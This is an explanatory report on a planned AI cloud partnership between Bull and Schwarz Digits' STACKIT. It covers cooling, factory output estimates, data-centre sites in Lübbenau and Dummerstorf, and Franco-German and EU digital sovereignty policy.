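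Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree. For water it is about 4.19 kilojoules, and for air about 1. Take a cabinet that gives off 100 kilowatts (100 kilojoules per second), and let the coolant warm up by 10 degrees:

- Water: 100 ÷ (4.19 × 10) ≈ 2.4 kilograms per second, or about 2.4 litres.
- Air: 100 ÷ (1 × 10) ≈ 10 kilograms per second, or about 8 cubic metres.

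Cooling with air therefore takes more than 3,000 times the volume that cooling with water does. Air would have to blow through a cabinet door of roughly 1.2 square metres at about 25 kilometres an hour, continuously. At 180 kilowatts, the same calculation gives 4.3 litres of water per second or about 15 cubic metres of air per second, and fans become impractical.

NVIDIA lists an inlet water temperature of 45°C for the rack, and European outdoor air is almost always cooler than that. An operator can therefore usually shed the heat with outdoor radiators instead of refrigeration machines, which use a lot of electricity. The water warms by 10 degrees in the rack and leaves at 55°C, which is warm enough for some heating networks. Bull aims to supply the local heating network in Angers with 5 gigawatt-hours a year of heat from machines under test at its factory there. That is an average of about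 570 kilowatts, or roughly the heat from six 100-kilowatt cabinets running continuously.

Liquid cooling complicates the choice of site. A hall built for air-cooled servers needs new pipes, pumps and heat exchangers, and often stronger floors. This work could take longer than delivering the servers.

### What the Green500 says about Bull's machines

Bull's best public evidence of efficiency is its result in the Green500 of June 2026. The list ranks supercomputers by calculations per second per watt while they solve a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) puts KAIROS, a Bull machine at the University of Toulouse, first with 73.28 gigaflops per watt (a gigaflop is a billion calculations per second). ROMEO-2025, also in France, came second, and an extension to the German climate computing centre's Levante came third with 69.43. According to Bull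 (2026), this was the fifth edition in a row with a Bull system in first place and the second in which Bull took the top three places.

Size partly explains the three machines' order in the efficiency ranking. All three have the same architecture, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) notes that the efficiency of such systems tends to fall slightly as they grow, which favours the smallest. KAIROS draws less than 50 kilowatts and ranked only 446th for speed, so a large AI installation with the same parts would probably be a little less efficient.

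NVIDIA also deserves much of the credit. It reports that the first eight systems all use its GPUs and that the top four, including one in the UK, use the same Grace Hopper generation. Bull's design and cooling may account for the remaining lead, but the ranking doesn't show how much each company contributed. Szczepanski (2026), in *Supercomputers*, calls Bull's result a genuine industrial achievement but adds that it does not fully reflect an ability to develop the most advanced AI models. The test also uses 64-bit arithmetic, whereas AI mostly uses much lower precision.

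The organisers published the next edition on 16 November 2026. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and no change among the ten fastest. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER stayed fifth for speed and that several of the EU's machines rank well in the new Green500. With so few newcomers, the top of the efficiency list may not have changed much, but it is unconfirmed whether Bull still holds all three places.

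This record is also an imperfect guide to the planned system because the three winners are BullSequana XH3000 supercomputers, which Bull designed. The Vera Rubin NVL72 follows an NVIDIA rack design that more than 80 other companies support. If STACKIT bought NVL72 racks, NVIDIA would already have settled much of the cooling inside the cabinet, and Bull's experience would matter mainly for installing and testing the racks and connecting them to the building. Bull's newer XH3500, which it is to supply to Sweden, would use more of Bull's engineering.

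### Why a cloud operator would want OCP servers

The partners want to design servers together later, and these would follow Open Compute Project (OCP) standards. OCP began in 2011, when Facebook published the designs of its data-centre equipment. Its specifications now cover rack dimensions, the power supply, network cards, the connectors between boards and the software interface that operators use to monitor machines. More recent work includes liquid cooling.

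A common rack design can make power supply simpler and more efficient. In an OCP rack, shared power units feed a metal bar at the back, and each server plugs into it, so the servers do not need their own mains power supplies. The bar in the current design runs at about 48 volts, compared with 12 volts in older servers. Delivering 100 kilowatts takes around 8,300 amperes at 12 volts and 2,100 at 48. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so the same bar loses one sixteenth as much at 48 volts.

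The larger benefit for a company such as Schwarz Digits is probably commercial. An operator with thousands of servers wants one stock of spare parts, one repair procedure and a second manufacturer to buy from if the first raises its prices. The customer would depend less on Bull, though Bull could still earn money from design, assembly and support.

OCP designs do not make accelerators interchangeable. A server for NVIDIA GPUs usually can't take AMD ones without a different board and software. NVIDIA contributed parts of an earlier NVL72 rack design to OCP in 2024, so a joint server based on OCP designs could still contain the same chips as the Foxconn machines. The partners have not said which OCP designs they would use.

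### How the cloud divides a machine

Software has to divide up a finished server before it is much use to a cloud customer. Public clouds generally do this with a hypervisor, a program that runs several virtual machines on one physical server. Each virtual machine has its own operating system and a fixed share of memory, and the processor stops it from reading another machine's share. Many applications run in containers, lighter packages that share an operating system. Virtual networks keep customers' traffic separate even when it travels over the same cable.

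Storage is usually on separate machines, so data survives when a server fails. STACKIT's object storage, which keeps files under unique names and delivers them on request, already serves the pictures on the Schwarz Digits website.

GPUs are harder to share than ordinary processors. The operator has several options:

- It can attach a whole GPU, or eight of them, to one customer's virtual machine. This gives predictable speed but wastes money whenever the customer has nothing to run.
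- It can split one GPU into fixed slices, each with its own memory. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have allowed up to seven, which suits small models.
- It can run a model itself and let many customers send requests to it. The customers then pay by the token and never handle a GPU.

In an NVL72 rack, the operator would also have to divide the NVLink connections so that one customer's GPUs cannot reach another's, and wipe the memory before the next customer uses it. None of this work is new, but it differs from running a supercomputer, where operators usually give a research group many entire servers for a few hours. STACKIT's staff would probably do most of the work. The partners have not said which way of sharing they would choose, though the third uses the hardware best when customers mainly want answers from a model.

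STACKIT's current AI range is mostly other companies' software, including Aleph Alpha's. On 17 September 2026, Schwarz Digits added two data companies: Celonis, a German firm whose software traces how work moves through an organisation, and Snowflake, an American firm that stores and analyses large data sets. In June it had introduced a Codesphere platform on which public bodies can build and run applications, as described in its *Der Sovereign Stack im Public Sector*. German Edge Cloud uses STACKIT to deliver a system for collecting and processing factory data.

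### Bull's AI platform and its place in the catalogue

The BullSequana AI platform would sit between the cloud and the customer's application. The fullest public description comes from the Swedish Mimer contract, where Bull says the platform combines data and AI software for the "development, governance and operation" of AI systems. Bull did not publish a component list with that description.

In development, a team connects its data, picks a model and tests it, and may train it further on its own examples. Governance covers who may use which data and model, which version is in use, and what records the organisation keeps. Operation means starting more copies of the application when demand rises, watching for errors, and replacing a model without interrupting users. Many companies assemble all this from free software, but they need specialists to keep the pieces working together. Bull's ready-made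 industry environments are meant to spare them that work.

Bull says it developed the platform's software capabilities entirely in Europe. Erik Lindahl, the director of NAISS, the Swedish organisation that will run the Mimer machine, praised Bull's commitment to open source, meaning software whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. The partners call the platform an "open and modular environment" in the German release that APA-OTS distributed. If that is accurate, a customer could replace one part, such as the language model, and keep the rest. Bull's descriptions include neither prices nor a list of supported models, so it is hard to judge how easy switching would be.

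The Marketplace listing would mainly change how customers buy the platform. A hospital or manufacturer that already uses STACKIT could order the platform through its existing account, probably pay for it on the same bill and start it on machines in the same cloud. Without the listing, it would have to negotiate a contract with Bull, find machines to run the software on and have someone install it. A public body may save the most time if its contract with STACKIT allows Marketplace orders. If not, it may still have to run a tender.

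Marketplaces commonly offer platforms in two forms, and the partners have not said which they intend for this listing. Bull could run the platform as a service for all its customers, in which case its staff might have some access to the systems that hold customer data. Or the customer could install a copy in its own part of STACKIT, keeping more control but also doing more of the maintenance.

### What "SAP RISE integration" could mean

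Many companies still run older versions of SAP's software on their own machines, and SAP plans to end standard maintenance for these versions at the end of 2027. Under RISE with SAP, a customer pays a subscription, SAP is responsible for running the newer software, and a cloud company supplies the machines it runs on. When Schwarz Digits launched RISE on STACKIT in September, it advertised competitive prices and said European companies were under historically high pressure to move their data into the cloud.

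RISE therefore works on STACKIT without Bull, so "integration" must refer to something extra, possibly hardware. SAP's current database, HANA, keeps its working data in main memory instead of fetching it from disk, so a large company may need a server with many terabytes of memory. HANA needs hardly any GPUs. Besides supercomputers, Bull builds business servers in Angers, and STACKIT could use these for SAP customers.

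The second possibility is to use AI to answer questions about a customer's business data. A purchasing manager might ask which suppliers delivered late last quarter, and Bull's platform would translate the question into a database query, fetch the figures from SAP and write a short answer. The software would have to respect SAP's permissions, or a clerk could use the AI to look up the managing director's salary. Building this would be harder than buying servers, but it would be more valuable to customers.

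The release mentions SAP right after the jointly designed servers and alongside large supercomputing projects, which slightly favours the hardware reading of "integration", though companies often use the word in both senses.

### Supercomputers and quantum machines in a cloud

Cloud customers expect a machine within minutes and keep it as long as they pay, whereas supercomputer users submit a job, state how many servers it needs, and wait in a queue until a scheduling program finds room. To join the two systems, the operators need a common login, a way for the cloud to place jobs in the queue, and billing for the time used. They must also move data between them, which takes more than two hours for 10 terabytes at 10 gigabits per second. Bull has promised "cloud-style access" of this kind for the Swedish supercomputer.

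An AI rack is also a poor substitute for a scientific supercomputer. At the NVL72's listed 64-bit speed, it would take more than 400 racks to reach an exaflop, roughly JUPITER's speed. A serious HPC project would probably use different hardware from STACKIT's AI service, even if customers reached both through the same account.

A quantum computer would be connected to the cloud remotely to assist ordinary computers. An ordinary computer prepares a short sequence of operations, the quantum computer runs it perhaps thousands of times, and the ordinary computer uses the results to choose what to try next. Customers may first get a simulator, an ordinary computer that imitates a quantum one, since Bull already makes these in Angers. The memory a simulator needs doubles with each added qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. A straightforward simulation of 40 qubits takes about 17.6 terabytes,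 and is the largest that would fit in the fast memory of one NVL72 rack.

### A hospital questions its patient files

Suppose the partners have built the system and a hospital uses it to let doctors ask questions about patient files. A doctor about to prescribe an antibiotic types, "Has this patient ever reacted badly to penicillin?" The patient's file contains 300 pages of letters, laboratory results and nursing notes.

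The hospital's application first checks who the doctor is and whether she is treating this patient. Bull's platform could handle the rules for this, but the hospital has to supply them. The check comes before any search, because a language model can't reliably withhold text it has been given.

Next, the application finds the relevant passages. When the hospital loaded its files into STACKIT's storage, software cut them into short passages and turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software now converts the question in the same way and looks for the closest matches within this one patient's file. A letter from 2011 that mentions "a rash after amoxicillin" can turn up even though it doesn't contain the word "penicillin". The application combines the ten best passages and the question into a prompt of about 5,000 tokens.

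STACKIT then sends the encrypted prompt over the hospital's private virtual network to a server that runs the model. The hospital might have that server to itself, or it might share the model with other customers, in which case STACKIT keeps each customer's requests separate. The network design does not determine whether a foreign authority could legally demand the data at this point.

If the model has 100 billion parameters at one byte each, it takes up 100 GB and fits on a single Rubin GPU, so the hospital doesn't need the other 71 GPUs or NVLink. Several GPUs would each hold part of a larger model and exchange results for every token. The single GPU first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes about a million billion calculations, or well under a second at the chip's rated speed.

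Then it writes the answer. Each token requires one pass through the 100 GB of parameters, which takes at least 5.2 milliseconds, so an answer of 400 tokens takes about two seconds. During that time the GPU and its share of the site use roughly 5 kilojoules, enough to warm an eighth of a litre of cooling water by 10 degrees. In practice each pass would serve many users, so the energy for one answer would be much smaller.

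The answer comes back with references to the passages the model used, and the platform records who asked, when, and which version of the model produced it. The model may still have missed a note in a badly scanned letter or reported a suspected allergy as confirmed. Faster chips and European servers do not prevent such errors, so the doctor reads the 2011 letter before she prescribes.

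## How much AI computing could the partners supply?

Bull's factory in Angers makes about 12 racks a month. If each rack held 72 accelerators, as NVIDIA's NVL72 does, that would be roughly 10,000 accelerators a year, or 20,000 if Bull doubles its output again in 2027. But much of this output must first go to two large public supercomputers, and the Schwarz Group's next big data centre is not due to open until the end of 2027. STACKIT could plausibly have a few thousand accelerators from Bull by early 2028, but getting tens of thousands would probably take several years. These are estimates of what the companies could supply, not amounts they have agreed on.

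### The factory in Angers

In early October 2026, Bull opened a new production building in Angers. It is the main part of an €80 million reconstruction of the site, which will continue until 2028. Bull says the new site covers 20,000 square metres, including 10,700 for production, and has twice the previous capacity. Public grants pay for about €2.9 million of the project.

Bull's executives told Reuters that output had already risen from six racks a month to 12, and that the plant could reach 24 in 2027 if demand keeps growing (Tuoi Tre News' *French supercomputer maker Bull doubles output to boost Europe's AI ambitions* (2026)). Bull's press release mentions "twice the capacity" but doesn't give the number of machines.

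The amount of computing in a rack also varies. The factory builds systems with NVIDIA, AMD, Intel or European processors, depending on what the customer wants, and a rack of business servers might contain no accelerators.

Bull launched Open Factory alongside the new building, a programme that offers part of the factory's production capacity to other companies working on AI, advanced computing and quantum technology. Some of these companies make equipment outside Europe and want to move production to Europe, while others need help manufacturing a laboratory prototype in quantity. The programme should keep the plant busy between supercomputer orders, but more companies will also compete for the same floor space.

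### What Foxconn adds

The first Open Factory project is the June agreement with Foxconn. Foxconn builds the servers and runs the first tests on them in Pardubice, and Bull finishes them in Angers. Bull (2026) expects an initial investment of more than €120 million for the French part. That is 50% more than the cost of rebuilding the factory, but Bull doesn't say who will pay or whether the two sums overlap.

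Bull and Foxconn may later work on designs other than the Vera Rubin NVL72, according to StorageNewsletter's *Bull and Foxconn Advance European AI Infrastructure with Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). NVIDIA says the platform is in full production, so Bull does not have to wait for the chip to be finished.

Foxconn's factory in Pardubice is unlikely to limit production, since Foxconn's revenue is about 300 times Bull's. Bull's factory in Angers could, because every rack has to pass through it. Testing a complete rack takes floor space, cooling water and as much electricity as the rack will use in service.

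It is unclear whether the 12 or 24 racks a month include racks from the Foxconn line. The Reuters report describes that line separately, which suggests that its output may be additional. If so, the estimates below are too low. Neither company has published a production target for the line, and they also plan to sell to customers in India and Latin America, so STACKIT would get only part of the line's output.

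### The supercomputers ahead in the queue

Bull has received more orders in 2026 than in any previous year, Le Roux told Reuters. The two largest are Alice Recoque, the exascale machine for France, and LUMI-AI, for Finland. Alice Recoque takes up 94 racks and costs the French government and the EU €554 million. Bull is to deliver it in stages from the end of 2026. LUMI-AI should start operating in the second half of 2027, according to Marchandon in *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*. Bull's executives said the old factory could not have built both at once.

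At six racks a month, Alice Recoque alone would have occupied the plant for almost 16 months. At 12 it takes about eight.

Bull has not given a rack count for LUMI-AI. If it costs as much per rack as Alice Recoque, its €387.8 million would buy about 66 racks, bringing the total to 160. The estimate is crude because the two prices may cover different amounts of maintenance and other services. The next table starts in October 2026, subtracts those 160 racks, and converts the rest to accelerators at 72 per rack.

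| Output in 2027 | Racks built, October 2026 to December 2027 | Left after both supercomputers | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 a month all year | 180 | 20 | 1,440 |
| 12 until June, then 24 | 252 | 92 | 6,624 |
| 24 a month all year | 324 | 164 | 11,808 |

The middle row seems the most realistic, since Bull has said only that it can reach 24 during 2027. Bull had already started on Alice Recoque before October, which frees some capacity, but other orders reduce it, including the machines for the German climate computing centre and the Mimer AI Factory in Sweden. Bull also has to finish most of LUMI-AI by about the middle of 2027, so a large batch for STACKIT would probably leave Angers late that year.

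### From racks to accelerators

Once those two orders are out of the way, the whole factory could in theory work for cloud customers. The formula is simple:

*accelerators per year = racks per month × 12 × accelerators per rack*

The power these accelerators need is harder to pin down, because published figures for the same rack differ:

- NVIDIA gives 227 kilowatts as the maximum design power of one Vera Rubin rack. It covers the rack alone.
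- Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a design offered by an American server maker, allows 5 megawatts for 16 racks, or about 313 kilowatts each. The racks themselves need up to 3.6 megawatts of that, and the remainder is presumably for networks, storage, cooling and a reserve.
- NVIDIA's estimate for a 100-megawatt site implies only 180 kilowatts a rack, even with everything else included.

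The lowest figure probably assumes that the racks rarely all draw peak power at the same time. NVIDIA sells software that uses the spare power to run more racks on the same supply. An operator that rents machines to customers can't be sure when they will all be busy, so Supermicro's figure is the more cautious basis for planning.

| Racks a month | Racks a year | Accelerators a year | Site power needed, at 313 kW a rack |
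|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (before October 2026) | 72 | 5,184 | 22.5 MW |
| 12 (now) | 144 | 10,368 | 45 MW |
| 24 (possible in 2027) | 288 | 20,736 | 90 MW |

How useful 10,000 accelerators are depends on the job. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a convenient marker for a large model. Suppose a developer had all 10,368 GPUs, each with a 16-bit speed of 4 petaflops, and got 40% of that speed in practice:

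*10²⁵ ÷ (10,368 × 4 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 600,000 seconds, or seven days*

So one year of output at the current rate would be enough to train a large model quickly, but only if the racks were all in one place and one customer could use all of them. A cloud that divides them among hundreds of customers could not offer this.

Answering requests takes much less computing than training a model. If each of a rack's 72 GPUs runs its own copy of a 100-billion-parameter model and handles 50 requests at once, the rack can work on 3,600 answers at the same time. Most hospitals and public authorities would need only a small part of a rack, so the partners could serve many of the customers they describe with a few dozen racks.

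### Lübbenau

The Schwarz Group runs seven data centres in Germany and Austria, and STACKIT could put its first Bull servers in one of them. But those sites might need refitting for liquid cooling, and older ones may not have enough spare power for a large installation. The data centre under construction at Lübbenau, about 80 kilometres south-east of Berlin, would suit the servers better.

Schwarz Digits broke ground in Lübbenau in November 2025, on the 13-hectare site of a former power station. The company's *Ground-breaking ceremony in Lübbenau* (2025) gives the investment as €11 billion, the largest in its history, and the initial connected load as about 200 megawatts. The design uses direct liquid cooling, so the building should suit Bull's machines without a refit. The town's heating network is to take the waste heat, at up to 50°C, from 2028.

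Three of the site's six planned modules should be operating by the end of 2027, according to *Germany hopes new data centre can help bring ‘digital sovereignty’*, an AFP report carried by FOX 41 Yakima. The site was almost bare at the time of the ceremony. Nine months later, two modules had complete shells, as a photograph in Lausitzer Rundschau's *Rechenzentrum in Lübbenau* shows. This is decent progress, but the shells are the easier part. The builders still have to install transformers, emergency power, cooling and cables before any servers can run.

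About €2.5 billion of the budget is for construction, according to Baltic News' *Massive new data centre to be built in Germany by Lidl*. That leaves €8.5 billion, presumably mostly for computing equipment. This is almost 12 times Bull's annual revenue and by far the largest known sum that could go to the kind of servers Bull sells. Schwarz Digits has not said which manufacturers will receive the money.

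Schwarz Digits says Lübbenau could eventually hold up to 100,000 GPUs. With 200 megawatts, each GPU would have 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment. Even NVIDIA's most optimistic figure for Rubin is 2.5 kilowatts. The company may have based its number on an earlier chip that needed less power, or it may expect a larger grid connection later, since it calls the 200 megawatts "initial".

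### Dummerstorf

On 27 August 2026, the Schwarz Group announced a second large site, at Dummerstorf near Rostock on the Baltic coast. It plans to invest up to €5.6 billion there by 2033, according to Schwarz Gruppe's *Geplante Milliarden-Investition in Infrastruktur und Digitalisierung*. The state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern will contribute up to €120 million.

Hesse (2026), in *Deutschland bekommt ein neues KI-Rechenzentrum für 5,6 Milliarden Euro*, reports that the data centre is planned to reach 240 megawatts by 2033, subject to permits, and could expand to 1 gigawatt by 2045. He adds that the group has not yet settled the technical details, including how many cloud and AI chips to install.

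Dummerstorf is due to open much later than Lübbenau. A representative of the group told residents in September that construction should start in late 2027 or early 2028 and that the centre should go online in 2032 (Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Geplanter Baustart für Dummerstorfer Rechenzentrum Ende 2027* (2026)). Its capacity will at first serve the Schwarz Group's own needs, such as deliveries, payments and loyalty programmes, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe baut riesiges Rechenzentrum bei Rostock* (2026). Hesse says the capacity is for both the group and Schwarz Digits' cloud and AI services, so the order of priority may still change.

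Dummerstorf's budget also suggests a different kind of site from Lübbenau. Dummerstorf would cost about €23 million per megawatt, while Lübbenau would cost €55 million, including €12.5 million for construction. If construction costs are similar at both, Dummerstorf has about €11 million per megawatt left for equipment, a quarter of the amount at Lübbenau. Either the group plans to fill much of the site with cheaper, ordinary servers, or the published sum leaves out part of the equipment.

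| | Lübbenau | Dummerstorf |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | €11 billion | Up to €5.6 billion |
| Power | About 200 MW at first | 240 MW by 2033; perhaps 1 GW by 2045 |
| Opening | Three of six modules by the end of 2027 | 2032 |
| Progress | Two shells complete in August 2026 | Construction not started; subject to permits |
| Role for Bull | None announced | None announced |

The Schwarz Group planned both sites before it signed the MoU with Bull, and no public document reserves space for Bull at either. The group will need servers for both sites with or without Bull.

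### How long Bull would need to fill them

Suppose that Schwarz Digits did fill a whole site with NVL72 racks from Angers, and that Bull made 24 a month and sold every one to this customer. The result depends heavily on the power allowed for each rack:

| Power per rack | Lübbenau, 200 MW | Dummerstorf, 240 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 180 kW (NVIDIA's dense site) | 80,000 GPUs, 46 months | 96,000 GPUs, 56 months |
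| 227 kW (rack alone, at its maximum) | 63,400 GPUs, 37 months | 76,100 GPUs, 44 months |
| 313 kW (Supermicro's complete design) | 46,100 GPUs, 27 months | 55,300 GPUs, 32 months |

At today's 12 racks a month, all these times double. Based on Supermicro's figure, Bull would need more than two years to fill Lübbenau even at the higher rate and building for no one else. It would have to turn away its public customers, and the first racks would be more than two years old when the last ones arrived, so Schwarz Digits would more likely buy from several manufacturers. Bull might supply a module or part of one. The 92 racks in the middle row of the earlier table would need about 29 megawatts, slightly less than a sixth of Lübbenau's initial power.

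The numbers for Dummerstorf only illustrate its size. NVIDIA will have replaced Rubin several times by 2032, and nobody can say how much power that year's racks will draw.

### Next to Mistral and Stargate

A year of production from Bull's factory in Angers is a substantial amount of computing by European standards. The French AI developer Mistral is building a 44-megawatt data centre in France, according to NVIDIA. At 313 kilowatts a rack, it would have room for about 140 racks, or 10,100 Rubin GPUs. Bull's factory could fill it in a year at its present rate. Deutsche Telekom's AI data centre in Munich has a similar number of GPUs, 10,000, according to the industry blog Xpert.Digital, though they are older and slower than Rubin.

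The partners' computing supply would be small by American standards. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, supplies computing to OpenAI. In 2025 its developer, Crusoe, put the site's planned power at 1.2 gigawatts, nearly three times the 440 megawatts of Lübbenau and Dummerstorf combined. A site of that size would hold 3,840 Rubin racks, and Bull would need more than 13 years to build them at 24 a month. Abilene uses other chips, so this compares power and not speed, but no reasonable assumption about chips would close the gap.

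The comparison matters a great deal if the partners hope to host the training of models that compete with the best American ones, but less if the planned system is meant for hospitals, manufacturers and public authorities that mostly run models that are already trained.

### Memory

All these estimates assume that Bull can get the parts. Memory chips may be the hardest to get in 2026, because AI data centres have bought so many that supplies are short for everyone. Memory makers can't raise output quickly, since a new chip factory takes years to build.

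An AI rack needs two main kinds of memory. The GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor, which only three companies make in large quantities. The CPUs use LPDDR5X, the type found in phones and laptops. Supermicro's design has 864 terabytes of LPDDR5X for 16 racks, or 54 terabytes a rack, the same amount as in 4,500 phones with 12 gigabytes each. A year of production at 24 racks a month would use as much LPDDR5X as 1.3 million of those phones, plus about 6,000 terabytes of HBM.

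For the NVL72, NVIDIA delivers the GPUs with their HBM already attached, so Bull depends on how NVIDIA divides its supply among its customers. The largest American cloud companies order far more than Bull does and can commit to purchases years ahead. Foxconn may help because it is a major manufacturer of NVIDIA systems and has much more buying power than Bull.

Bull is more exposed to memory prices on the memory-heavy business servers it might supply for SAP, because it or its suppliers have to buy ordinary memory at the market price. If memory prices rise after Bull signs a fixed-price contract, its margin shrinks. If the contract lets Bull pass the increase on, STACKIT's customers pay more. The shortage therefore gives both companies a reason to hesitate over a large order, although a buyer who waits may end up further back in the queue.

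### Electricity

A data centre's servers may arrive before it has the power to run them. Running at its full 200 megawatts all year, the Lübbenau data centre would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly as much as 500,000 German households. A load of that size needs high-voltage lines, a substation and large transformers, and the grid operator must have enough spare capacity in the area.

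At Dummerstorf, the group's representative told residents that the start of construction depends largely on when the necessary power infrastructure is ready. The site could connect to the 380-kilovolt grid, and the region produces more wind power than it uses. But the site would still need a substation, and nearby wind farms don't supply steady power on calm days.

Lübbenau may be easier to connect to the grid because large power lines once served the old power station, though Schwarz Digits has not published the terms of its connection. A partial connection would still allow the site to open in part. By Supermicro's figures, every 10 megawatts that arrive late would idle 32 racks holding 2,304 GPUs, almost three months of Bull's current output.

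## What do France and Germany mean by digital sovereignty, and how do they promote it?

France and Germany define digital sovereignty as having the final say over the digital technology they use, which does not require making all of it at home. Their joint definition of June 2026 is not binding. The EU controls most of the policy tools that could turn it into orders for companies such as Bull and Schwarz Digits. The European Commission has awarded cloud contracts and is taking bids for very large AI computing centres, but its law on public purchases of cloud services is still a draft.

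### The Berlin summit

France and Germany held a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron attended, along with ministers from 23 EU member states. Companies pledged to invest more than €12 billion in Europe, according to the German Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*. The Chancellery gives no breakdown, but the total may include the €11 billion data centre that Schwarz Digits began building at Lübbenau the same month. If it does, the other pledges come to little more than €1 billion.

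Merz wants the state to be an "anchor customer", a large, dependable buyer whose orders give a young supplier enough income to grow. He promised federal officials "sovereign digital workplaces" within three years, but left open whether these would replace Microsoft Office. Parts of his Chancellery already use openDesk, the office package for which STACKIT became an approved provider in October 2026.

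heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* reports that Macron and Merz differed somewhat on how strongly to favour European companies. Macron wanted buyers to choose the European product wherever one exists, and complained that only the EU fails to favour its own companies. Merz did not reject "Buy European" clauses in public contracts, but he did not want to exclude any company that follows the rules. He also qualified his call for sovereignty with "where achievable".

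France and Germany agreed that the EU should apply the Digital Markets Act (DMA), its competition law for the largest online platforms, to cloud services. On the day of the summit, the European Commission opened three investigations. Two concern whether particular cloud companies count as "gatekeepers" with extra duties, and the third concerns whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in the cloud market. By June 2026 the Commission had not designated any cloud provider as a gatekeeper, according to its draft law on cloud purchases, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

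### The joint definition

The German digital ministry (BMDS) published the joint paper on 17 June 2026, at the start of the VivaTech trade fair in Paris. Officials from the ministry, the Chancellery and the French directorate for enterprise had spent several months writing it.

France and Germany define digital sovereignty as the ability to develop, supply, use, adapt and control digital technology, including hardware, independently and securely. The aim is to let the EU, a state, a public authority or a private organisation act on its own and have "final decision-making authority" over its activities.

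The definition has a defensive side, protection from foreign pressure, and an industrial side, the growth of European suppliers. A policy may serve only one of them. For example, keeping tax files on a computer with no internet connection protects them but does not help European suppliers grow. A grant to a chip start-up may help create an industry, but it does not make government files safer today.

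The paper breaks the definition down into six dimensions:

| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Power to enforce rules | Governments and users can make suppliers keep to their conditions | A buyer chooses a provider whose top holding company has its headquarters in the EU |
| Ability to design and use technology | Europe has the research, skills and staff to master key technologies | A ministry employs enough specialists to buy and run its own systems |
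| Value created in Europe | Jobs, research and suppliers are in the EU | A cloud company keeps its core development and critical support there |
| Data protection | The most sensitive data is safe from attackers and from foreign laws | A hospital has to use privacy-enhancing technology, such as encryption |
| Substitutability | Customers can change supplier in reasonable time and at reasonable cost | A city insists on open interfaces and an exit plan before it signs |
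| Resilient infrastructure | Critical systems run under domestic control and have reliable supplies | A data centre buys components from several manufacturers |

A provider can do well on one dimension and badly on another. A French cloud company with a closed database format passes the headquarters test, but its customers would find it hard to switch providers. An American company that offers only open-source software fails that test, but its customers could move the same software to a European provider fairly easily.

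### How strict is it?

The paper is "legally non-binding", and the two governments address it mainly to the Commission and the other member states. It leaves out defence and national security, sets no conditions for what private companies buy, and commits neither government to any spending. Companies can use it to check their dependence on suppliers.

The governments want requirements to rise with the risk. A town could apply few of them to its swimming-pool bookings and many more to its residents' social security files. This keeps costs down where a failure or leak would do little harm.

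They also allow strength in one dimension to make up for weakness in another, depending on the context. A cloud service that depends on American chips might make up for it with European ownership, open-source software and staff in the EU. This is realistic, since hardly any provider could meet every criterion today. But the paper contains no weights or minimum scores, so two authorities could assess the same service and reach opposite conclusions.

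Suppliers from "trusted international partner" countries can also qualify under certain conditions. The governments expect such countries to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law and to meet basic data protection standards, but they do not list any. This wording can fit both the French and German positions at the summit, because Macron can point to the preference for companies headquartered in the EU and Merz to the exception for partners. The two governments leave open whether the United States counts as a trusted partner, which is the question with the most money at stake.

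Alongside the paper, France and Germany announced plans to revive the Franco-German Forum for the Future, a platform for talks between companies and officials. One of its first tasks is a joint catalogue of sovereign digital products. A listing could help advertise a Franco-German offer such as the one Bull and Schwarz Digits plan, but nobody would have to buy from the catalogue.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

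The European Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026. The package includes the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is the part that could require public bodies to change what they buy. It also includes a strategy for open-source software and a revised Chips Act, which would make it easier for the EU to invest directly in cross-border semiconductor projects.

The Commission bases its argument on market shares. EU providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed flat since, while three non-EU hyperscalers control over 70%. The market has grown a lot, so EU providers may well have increased their sales even as their share fell.

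The act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. The short descriptions here follow Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*:

| Level | Main requirement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | The provider itself |
| 2 | Proof of independence from non-EU countries | Independent auditor |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | Independent auditor |
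| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference | Independent auditor |

A national authority would then recognise the service, and the other member states could object. A service that misses any requirement at a lower level can't reach a higher one. This is stricter than the Franco-German paper, where a strength may offset a weakness.

Companies from outside the EU could reach level 3 only if the Commission approved their home country. The country would have to protect personal data to EU standards, keep its cloud market and public contracts open to EU companies, and have no power to make a provider cut off or degrade a service. American sanctions can force American companies to stop serving a customer, so the United States would probably fail the last condition.

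Member states would have a year after the act enters into force to identify the public activities that help to preserve public order, for example in justice, policing or health care. For these, authorities could buy only services at level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the risk. All other public bodies would need level 1. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* notes that member states would carry out the assessment, but the Commission could impose a different level if it found a country's choice inadequate.

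An authority that had to change provider would get at most 12 months to do so. In exceptional cases it could buy an unrecognised service:

- if no recognised service, or reasonable alternative, could do the job;
- if a similar tender within the past year had attracted no suitable bids;
- if compliance would make the purchase disproportionately expensive.

The cost exception may turn out to be the widest, because the act does not define "disproportionate".

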